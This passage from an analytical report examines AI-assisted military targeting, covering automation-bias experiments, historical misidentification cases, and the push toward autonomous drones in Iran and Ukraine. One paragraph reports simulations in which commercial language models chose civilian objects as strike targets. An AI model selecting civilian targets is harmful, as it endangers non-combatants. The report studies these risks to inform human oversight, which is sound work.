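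Whether faster targeting leads to more mistaken strikes depends on whether the target list grows with the capacity to strike it. If the list is fixed, striking faster only ends the war sooner. Thirteen thousand targets at a 1% error rate produce 130 mistakes whether the campaign lasts 38 days or two years, and a shorter war spares civilians much other harm. But there are signs that the list does grow. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one AI system produced about 100 targets a day, where the military had previously found about 50 a year. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target" in Iran. US forces had struck 5,500 targets by then and went on to strike another 7,500. Trump often exaggerates, and Iran could have moved or repaired things in the meantime, but that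 many further strikes suggest the list was not fixed.

Critics worry more that approval will become a routine formality than that any single decision will be rushed. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House makes this point in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In September, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official statements are not enough to refute these warnings, because they give the number of targets and the time saved, but not how long reviewers spent on each target or what share they rejected.

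The time that software saves can also be used to check targets. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to the Bloomberg investigation. A computer could do this for a thousand targets overnight. But a person still has to follow up each warning, and if it takes an hour to find out what a building at the edge of a base is used for, the commander has to accept fewer strikes that day.

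## Do people check the machine's advice when time is short?

Evidence on how well people check a machine's advice comes mostly from experiments with cadets, doctors and paid volunteers, because official accounts of the war with Iran don't describe the reviews themselves. Psychologists look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves a strike on a water tanker because software labelled it a missile launcher. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative, as when an officer lets a real launcher escape because he distrusts a correct label.

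### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

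Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some rounds included no advice. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

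The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants had 10 seconds for the first identification in some rounds and 7 in others, but the 7-second rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of having less time can't be separated from the effect of seeing less of the aircraft. The researchers mention no time limit on the second decision, when participants weigh the advice.

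On the easier rounds, the cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all AI trials (20 of 516), including those with good advice, and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the algorithm. They write that they examined cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each,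 with AI advice in 44% of them, so all the trials with AI advice would number about 519, and the analysis includes 516. The result on wrong advice is more reliable because it counts only people who changed their minds.

The cadets did better than the public even after adjustment for practice scores, and the researchers tentatively credit military training. The adjustment matters because the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, close to chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested, as an officer should. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing,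 and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

The public group came from a larger survey of about 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right, and the percentages measure reliance rather than error. The pattern is still a reason for caution about a system with more than 100,000 users, most of whom probably know a moderate amount about AI.

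People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder, faster rounds. Time pressure may have made them rely more on the machine's advice, but the hidden parts of the aircraft could explain the increase equally well.

### Following random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, so its advice was useless by design. The participant could reverse the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

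In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3% of cases. Disagreement cut the online participants' accuracy from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

The participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted, which suggests that time alone doesn't produce a proper check. But the image no longer showed the symbol, so an extra minute gave them nothing to check the advice against. They also never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Those who deferred to the advice had been less confident, averaging about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own answers. Deferring to a partner that seems competent is understandable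 in that position. An officer is in much the same position if the software shows him a conclusion without the underlying picture, or if he never hears what earlier strikes hit.

People may accept a machine's identification of an object and still resist its advice on whether to attack. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is some reassurance about how the commander will judge whether a strike is justified, but that judgement still depends on someone having identified the truck correctly.

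### Less time, more reliance

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured the effect of time pressure by varying only the viewing time. They showed 129 volunteers in the United States pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After a first answer, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right in 92.3% of cases, and gave a final answer.

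Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after two seconds of viewing and in 14.8% after ten. Much of this extra reliance on the system's advice was sensible, because their first answers were less accurate when they had less time to look. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% overall and helped most in the two-second rounds.

The trials on which the system was wrong matter more for targeting. On those, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level with two seconds of viewing, by 45% with five and by 31% with ten. People with less time seem to have accepted more of the system's mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, also without statistical significance.

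Experts respond to a countdown too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with an AI program's estimates in front of them. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

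|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

If a doctor first estimates 20%, the program gives 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the reliance score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the program, and 1 means the doctor fully adopted its estimate. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on the program less.

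The countdown didn't make harmful reversals more frequent. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, a doctor changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one when the program's estimate was wrong. Of these, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. A judgement counted as correct if it put the sample on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic tests. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases on each side, that difference could be chance. Some of the 38 reversals may also have nothing to do with the program, since a doctor who looks at the same image two weeks apart won't always give the same answer.

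With the countdown running, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 15.3 points without the program and 12.2 points with it. Such advice can reduce total error and still introduce errors that a person working alone would not have made.

Older research suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on how reliable the advice is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that hurried participants in a simulated drone target-detection task depended more on the automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a thesis on simulated missile-strike planning, found that planners used the automation more often when time was short, though their general approach did not change significantly.

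Results on the effect of extra time are mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical staff, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, perhaps because they could see why it was right. But in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced over-reliance among users who trusted the system highly.

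An analyst who has seconds instead of minutes will therefore probably rely somewhat more on the software. The measured shifts are modest, about three percentage points in the face experiment and 0.06 on the pathologists' scale. The number of wrong strikes that result from such shifts depends mainly on how often the software is wrong and whether anyone notices its errors.

### Why accurate software makes mistakes harder to catch

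People check a reliable aid less carefully than an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Carelessness partly explains this, but there is also a statistical reason that would affect even a perfectly attentive reviewer.

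Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, and a reviewer who looks only at the picture judges each one correctly 90% of the time. His mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The table shows what happens if he objects whenever he disagrees with the software.

| Accuracy of the software | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals he objects to | Good proposals he objects to | Share of his objections that are right |
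|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. With the worst software, most of his objections are right. With the best, he still spots nine of the ten wrong targets, but he also objects to 99 good ones, so eleven out of twelve objections are false alarms. If he learns the outcomes, he and his commander will notice this and reasonably conclude that when he and the software disagree, the software is usually right. Once he stops objecting, the nine wrong targets he would have caught will be approved too.

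The face experiment shows the same dilemma with real people. Participants scored 78.9% using their own judgement but would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict of the system, so average accuracy alone would favour not checking. They overruled the system when it was right and also failed to correct many of its mistakes.

However, average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and some targeting mistakes are worse than others. A commander who acts on every objection in the bottom row gives up eleven good targets for each wrong strike he prevents. Whether that is too many depends on the targets, for example whether the good ones are launchers about to fire and whether the wrong one is a bus. Checking all 108 disputed targets again would lose fewer good ones, but there may not be much time for that on a day with a thousand strikes.

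Better software still usually means fewer wrong strikes. A headquarters that approves all 1,000 of the 99% system's proposals makes ten mistakes, while one that reviews the 80% system's proposals as carefully as in the table still approves 20 wrong ones. Maven's image recognition once became less accurate outside deserts, and such a drop is dangerous when nobody notices it. If a system that has been right 99% of the time falls to 80% after the first snow, reviewers who have stopped objecting will approve 200 wrong targets out of the next 1,000.

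This kind of trust can form quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A regular user of targeting software may have seen thousands of correct labels before the first serious mistake.

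### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of harmful distrust, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

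The official accounts are less clear-cut. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis detected the plane's civilian identification signal soon after take-off, but an operator also mistakenly linked the plane to a military signal from an aircraft still on the ground. The officer in charge of air defence accepted the link because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of signal. He did have a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor was working in a darkened room and had to allow for a late flight and a change of time zone, and he found no matching flight.

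In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the plane would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without the false military signal. Aegis had therefore supplied data from which the crew could have recognised an airliner, but had not identified the plane as one.

A stronger example is the crew's conclusion that the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing, one of the mistakes Crowe listed in Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked "exceptionally well", although its displays could have been clearer (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a less authoritative account, offers an explanation. The computer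 had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the Navy jet instead of the airliner. If so, he did check, but the check failed because the system had changed the numbers.

Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot accidents during the 2003 Iraq war in which the missile system's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" function, which is supposed to recognise friendly aircraft, contributed to three deaths. A mistake by the automated aid started the chain of failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings allowed it to continue. More doubt about the machine might have saved the Patriot's victims, but a general instruction to trust computers less would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655, who needed the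 crew to take more notice of what the machine was showing.

Because of the default settings, an operator who follows the unit's normal procedure may rely on the machine without ever having decided to trust it. The Patriot deaths therefore don't result only from individual operators trusting the machine too much.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The dispute over Israel's Lavender software is partly about the same distinction. Israel has used Lavender, which proposes people as targets, alongside Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checking that it was a man, which would be close to pure automation bias. The Israeli army rejected such accounts when they appeared in 2024 and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

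A December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin also cast doubt on the story. Kahn and colleagues cite it in a footnote, where they say the first reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. A footnote based on a single article does not settle the matter, and the officer may have described his own work accurately even if other units took longer. Outsiders don't have the records that would show how common 20-second reviews were.

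The two explanations differ on what more time would achieve. If officers trusted the software too much, a longer and more careful review would reject some of the wrong targets. If commanders had decided to accept a 90% certainty that a man belonged to an armed group, ten of every hundred approved targets could be the wrong person even after an hour's review of each, because the rules would allow the strike. Both explanations could be true. An officer whose orders require him to confirm only that the target is male has little reason to spend more than 20 seconds on the check.

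### What the experiments leave out

In most of the experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. The cadets, the pathologists and the volunteers in the drone and face experiments all did this. Targeting systems usually show the machine's answer first. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and then decides whether the label is right, so the analyst may have formed no independent judgement for the software to overturn. The radiologists were closer to this position, because they read the mammograms with the suggestions already in view. The order seems to matter. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a luggage-screening study that tried both orders, found that an aid could reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore show people checking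 more independently than analysts do in practice.

These studies also test only what happens when the software gives advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a strike, an example would be failing to look for a family that no program had flagged. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. If the same holds for drone video, a hurried analyst is more likely to overlook a bus than to report one by mistake.

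The machines in the experiments were also wrong unusually often. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, and the West Point researchers deliberately included wrong advice far more often than any armed force would tolerate from a real system. People become less watchful when an aid is nearly always right, so officers who have worked with good software for months may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets, who followed it one time in twelve.

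The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned the cadets a small number of bonus points, while combat adds fear, fatigue and superiors who want results. Laboratory studies usually create time pressure with a countdown. In pathology, as Rosbach and colleagues note, the pressure comes from a pile of waiting cases, and a targeting cell with a long queue is in a similar situation. Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more independent of the machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer deliberation generally went with better resistance to wrong advice. But participants with more at stake, who took longer, tended to defer to the AI's mistakes more often, although this difference was not statistically significant.

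However, an officer rarely decides alone. An analyst, a commander and a legal adviser may each catch what the others missed if they look at the evidence separately. If each assumes someone else has already checked, three approvals are little safer than one. Experiments on individuals can't show which of these happens in a headquarters.

Most of the experiments also involve a question with a simple answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. Language models can propose whole plans, which contain much more to check. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial models and found that all of them sometimes chose civilian objects as targets. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Llama 3.1 about 3.5. Those models are now old, and the armed forces would adapt a model before using it. No human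 reviewed the plans, so the simulations also don't show whether a tired officer would notice one civilian building in a list of forty targets.

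## Why do linked drones push armed forces toward more autonomy?

A satellite link lets a person approve a strike from hundreds of kilometres away only if the connection holds and the person has time to look. When either condition fails, an armed force can accept fewer strikes or let onboard software do more. That software might fly the drone, steer it into a truck that an operator has picked, or pick the truck itself. The case for letting software fly and steer is strong, but letting it pick the target requires a further argument, which has much less evidence to support it.

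### When the link fails near the target

Armies have good reason to put jammers near what they want to protect, so a drone may lose its link in the last few kilometres, just when its operator wants to look at the target. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that some drones then fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Ukrainian jamming crews have learned to exploit the second response. A drone that turns back achieves nothing, so its owner would rather have it finish the attack on its own.

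Jamming can also disrupt a drone's connection long before it nears its target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, so his drones had trouble keeping their connection from the moment of launch.

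Software that navigates without a signal helps in both cases. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, says it raised the strike success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures date from before June 2025, some interviewees sell such software, and success meant landing within a "reasonable radius". But the claimed gain is large enough that even half of it would be worth having.

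The same software could lock on to a target from about one kilometre away in combat, and from two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 185 km/h covers those distances in about 20 and 39 seconds. If an operator marks a truck and the link then fails, nobody can call the drone off for the last half minute or so. This matters if a bus pulls up beside the truck, but a person has still chosen the target. Software has to choose a target only if the link fails before anyone has found one, and even then the drone could abort or fly to coordinates that someone approved before launch.

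Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who now advises Ukraine's president, says Russian drones with autonomous guidance get through the two jamming "domes" over Kyiv, one of which blocks satellite navigation and the other radio control. He says these drones hit the city practically "at random". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him after an attack on 2 December 2026 that killed at least nine people and injured 49. His account suggests that autonomy helped the drones reach Kyiv but didn't direct them to specific targets. He doesn't explain how the guidance works, so his account doesn't prove that software selected the targets.

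An armed force can also respond to jamming with a better link. LB.ua (2026) reports that in May 2026 Russian military correspondents complained that electronic warfare no longer protected lorries near Mariupol because the Ukrainian drones used satellites. Over shorter distances, Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports that these made up 70% of the drones it used in September, up from about a fifth. A cable can't stretch 250 kilometres, but within its reach the operator keeps control to the end of the flight.

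Estimates of how much jamming matters differ widely. The Azov officer put electronic warfare at about 10% of all counter-drone efforts, while the 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) reports that the corps' own jamming stopped up to 95% of enemy drones. The officer was describing the effort that goes into stopping drones, most recently his own drones on roads far behind the front. The corps counted Russian drones it had stopped, including small quadcopters and FPV drones, and published this maximum on a day that honours electronic warfare troops. If both are roughly right, jamming is a strong reason to automate drones that depend on ordinary radio, and a weaker one for drones with a satellite link.

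A commander can't count on that lasting. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. The provider can also cut or slow the connection, as Ukrainian units learned in October. A unit that loses Starshield in the middle of a battle has an obvious reason to want drones that work without it.

### Twenty drones in two minutes

Suppose 20 drones reach their targets within two minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to review each target. The reviews take

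20 × 30 seconds = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

If 20 drones are due to reach their targets within two minutes and each target takes 30 seconds to review, one operator can review only four in time. The commander can assign five operators, stagger the arrivals over ten minutes, or leave the other 16 targets to software. One operator could also review all 20 in two minutes by spending six seconds on each, but can't check much in that time.

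The table shows how many operators it takes to review every target within the two minutes.

| Drones arriving within two minutes | 10 seconds per review | 30 seconds per review | 1 minute per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | 25 | 50 |

An attack with 20 LUCAS drones, which together cost about $700,000, would need five operators. That is a small number, given that a single Reaper needs a crew of two. But at the same ratio, 100 drones would need 25 operators, roughly the entire task force that Central Command set up for LUCAS.

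Staggering the drones requires no extra staff and works well against lorries on an undefended road, but not against an air-defence site, whose crew could then shoot at the drones one by one. The problem hardly exists for fixed targets, because staff can review 20 buildings the day before, although someone still has to watch for changes.

The Hornet campaign suggests that searching for targets strains operators more than the number of decisions they have to make. At about 110 drones a day, 30-second reviews would take 55 minutes in total. If each drone flew along a road for an hour before it found a truck, somebody would have to watch 110 hours of video. Software that detects trucks and alerts an operator saves nearly all of that time and leaves the decision with the operator. The Azov officer described much the same arrangement to TWZ.

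This division of labour has a weakness, because operators see only what the software has flagged, and people in a hurry tend to rely on a machine's advice. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief essay on Ukraine's experience, describes a program called Avengers that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. A large staff could review them all properly, but the essay warns that exhausted people will start to approve them with little scrutiny.

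Ukraine is also short of people, and Russia targets Ukrainian drone operators. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to get operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Remote flying protects operators and keeps their role, but it depends on good links to the drones.

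Few forces seem to have had to handle dozens of drones at once. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes today's swarms as one operator running several aircraft, and says nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, the head of Ukrainian electronic warfare, told Janes that Russian forces struggled to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once. He added that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet".

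### Software is cheaper than a satellite link

Shield AI, an American company that makes software for uncrewed aircraft, supplies Ukraine with "AI pilots" for attack drones. The AI pilot accounts for about $1,000 of the cost of an $8,000 drone that flies about 100 kilometres, according to Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*. At the price the Pentagon reportedly paid for satellite terminals, linking a swarm of 20 drones through two terminals instead of 20 saves $450,000. Putting a $1,000 module in every drone to keep the group together would cost $20,000. A module for LUCAS may well cost more, but it would have to cost $22,500 per drone to cancel out the saving.

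The module can also pay for itself through better aim. If one in ten of the $7,000 drones hits its target without the module, each hit costs $70,000. With the module, a drone costs $8,000, so the hit rate only has to rise from 10% to about 11.5% to make each hit cheaper.

These savings come from steering and coordination, and don't require software to pick the targets. Two terminals may not be able to carry 20 live videos, but they could probably carry one still picture from each drone, which is enough for an operator to approve or reject a target. But software would then choose the picture, and the bus might be just outside the frame. Limited bandwidth can therefore weaken the operator's control even where the rules haven't changed. Azov has little money to spare, but still thinks a link is worth having on a $6,000 drone.

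### Targets that may escape during approval

If a commander takes four minutes to approve an attack on a ship steaming at 37 km/h, the ship moves almost 2.5 kilometres. The Army plan that Trevithick and Altman describe, in which LUCAS drones would attack warships, faces this problem. But software that keeps the ship in view solves it without making the decision, because the drone can follow the ship while the commander thinks. LUCAS can reportedly fly for six hours (The Aviationist, 2026). A 400-kilometre flight takes about three, so the drone should have fuel left to circle.

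Waiting for a commander's approval is harder when the target can shoot back or hide. A warship's crew will try to shoot down a drone that circles within sight, and a missile launcher may reach a tunnel before the commander decides. An armed force that insists on approval will lose some of these targets. Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine seems to have published how often approval arrives too late.

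Defence against incoming drones is the most convincing case for skipping individual approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy attacking drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could cost more lives than it saves. That is plausible, since the defender can't choose when the attack comes and the target has nobody on board. But the Patriot deaths in 2003 show that a defensive system can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The argument is also harder to apply to an attack on a lorry on a road, because the lorry has a driver and the attacker usually chooses the time.

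### If a rival accepts less human control

The competition argument is that if an enemy lets software strike faster by not waiting for human approval, a force that insists on approval will lose fights it could have won. Newdick expects the debate over the US restriction to become more heated as adversaries drop theirs. Ukraine's defence AI chief told AP in April 2026 that "the future belongs to autonomous systems".

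There is some evidence that both sides in Ukraine have tried drones that attack without an operator's approval. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian radio expert's report from May 2025 of a Russian drone that selected its own targets and could strike them without authorisation. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. On the Ukrainian side, the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in 2024, ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to anyone, programmed to attack whatever they detected. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers.

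Evidence that dropping approval brings an advantage is harder to find. Kokhanovskyy says the ten drones hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck", a modest result. His side had to send other drones, with human operators, to find this out. A force whose drones have no link also learns little about their mistakes, which makes the software harder to improve. Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply roads, by contrast, has used linked drones, and in Azov's case an operator normally decides whether to strike.

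But commanders may act on what they fear the other side is doing. Nobody can tell from outside whether a drone's software waits for approval, so each side can easily assume that the other's drones attack without it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer who has accompanied drone units, describes a "race to the bottom" in which soldiers wear civilian clothes to avoid detection by drones. This makes it harder for software to tell soldiers from civilians and puts civilians in more danger.

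Armed forces also have self-interested reasons to keep human approval. A developer quoted in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* has left out automatic shooting because of concerns about friendly fire. "We can enable it," he says, but he first wants more experience and more feedback from the troops. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. This seems to conflict with the design of the Octopus, unless the rule has exceptions or crews approve its interceptions anyway.

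The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, so a person who looks at the target still catches many mistakes. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, goes too far in telling UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, though the pressure is real. Human review is a fragile safeguard because a force can easily remove it. Azov's drones can already attack without an operator, and the developer could switch on automatic shooting, so a frightened or hard-pressed command would only need to change an order.

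### Decoys and recognition errors

An operator who lets software choose the target also has to accept its mistakes. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Stepanenko cites the footage to explain why Russia and Ukraine put so much effort into fibre-optic drones instead. In June 2025 she concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer had told reporters in May that the technology was still "raw", and that small front-line drones struggled to follow moving targets and couldn't recognise them from 500 metres away.

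A year later, the scale had changed, if the unnamed defence source's figure of 10,000 Hornets in three months is roughly right. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the ministry describes software that finds the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, locks on to equipment of a designated type and steers the dive. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone that flies longer distances, the type on which the manufacturer had said progress would be easiest. He thought that guidance in the last part of the flight already worked fairly well on such drones.

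Stepanenko's title is therefore out of date for mid-range drones, but her distinction between locking on to a target and selecting one still matters. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI drone programmer in the National Guard calls what exists now "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

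Decoys remain a test of whether software should be given more autonomy. The ministry says its software distinguishes real equipment from imitations by shape, surface and engine heat, but it has published no error rates. Suppose a road holds 20 real launchers and 80 decoys, and the software recognises 90% of the real ones and rejects 90% of the decoys. It will attack 18 launchers and eight decoys, so almost a third of the drones will be wasted. An attacker with $6,000 drones might accept that. The same error rate would be appalling if the other 80 vehicles were civilian lorries, and software that is good at rejecting decoys won't necessarily recognise civilian vehicles.

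### Hivemind on LUCAS

In May 2026 the Pentagon chose Shield AI to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS drones for a pilot programme on swarms. Hivemind is meant to let one operator direct a group of drones that find their own routes, avoid obstacles and share out tasks. If the enemy shoots some down, the others change course, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms with Hivemind Software* (2026).

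The company's president, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ that one in ten attack drones in Ukraine used to hit its target, and that with the company's AI pilots the rate was now "10 out of 10 in terms of what we're seeing". He did not give the number of flights, the types of target or the level of jamming. If he meant ten actual attacks, drones that hit 80% of the time would have about a one-in-nine chance of hitting all ten targets, so his claim would be compatible with CSIS's older figures.

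Shield AI has shown that its Hivemind software can fly several aircraft together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Hivemind had flown Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a new type of uncrewed jet, in formation and through manoeuvres for air combat beyond visual range. Finding a launcher on the ground with a cheap propeller drone is a different problem. Tseng wanted test flights with LUCAS to begin in July, and the company planned an autumn demonstration with ten or more drones under one operator. As of early December, neither Shield AI nor the Pentagon seems to have published a result. According to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026), the Pentagon office in charge did not answer questions about the timetable, and Tseng would not say when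 the government might field the software.

Shield AI (2026) describes human control in two ways that seem to conflict. It says drones with Hivemind can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", but also that "humans remain in control of strike decisions". Tseng reconciles the two by comparing the drones to a cruise missile, where a person decides to use force and the AI makes sure that the weapon carries out the decision. The comparison holds if the swarm attacks only what a person has approved, whatever route it takes, but not if the drones find a new launcher on the way and decide among themselves which of them will attack it.

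Newdick describes the American rule as requiring a person "in or on the loop" for potentially deadly actions. The two are very different, because a person on the loop doesn't have to approve anything. If 20 drones choose their own targets and arrive within two minutes, a single operator has an average of six seconds to veto each one. This would satisfy the rule as stated, but not Shield AI's promise that people control strike decisions.

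### A command for autonomous warfare

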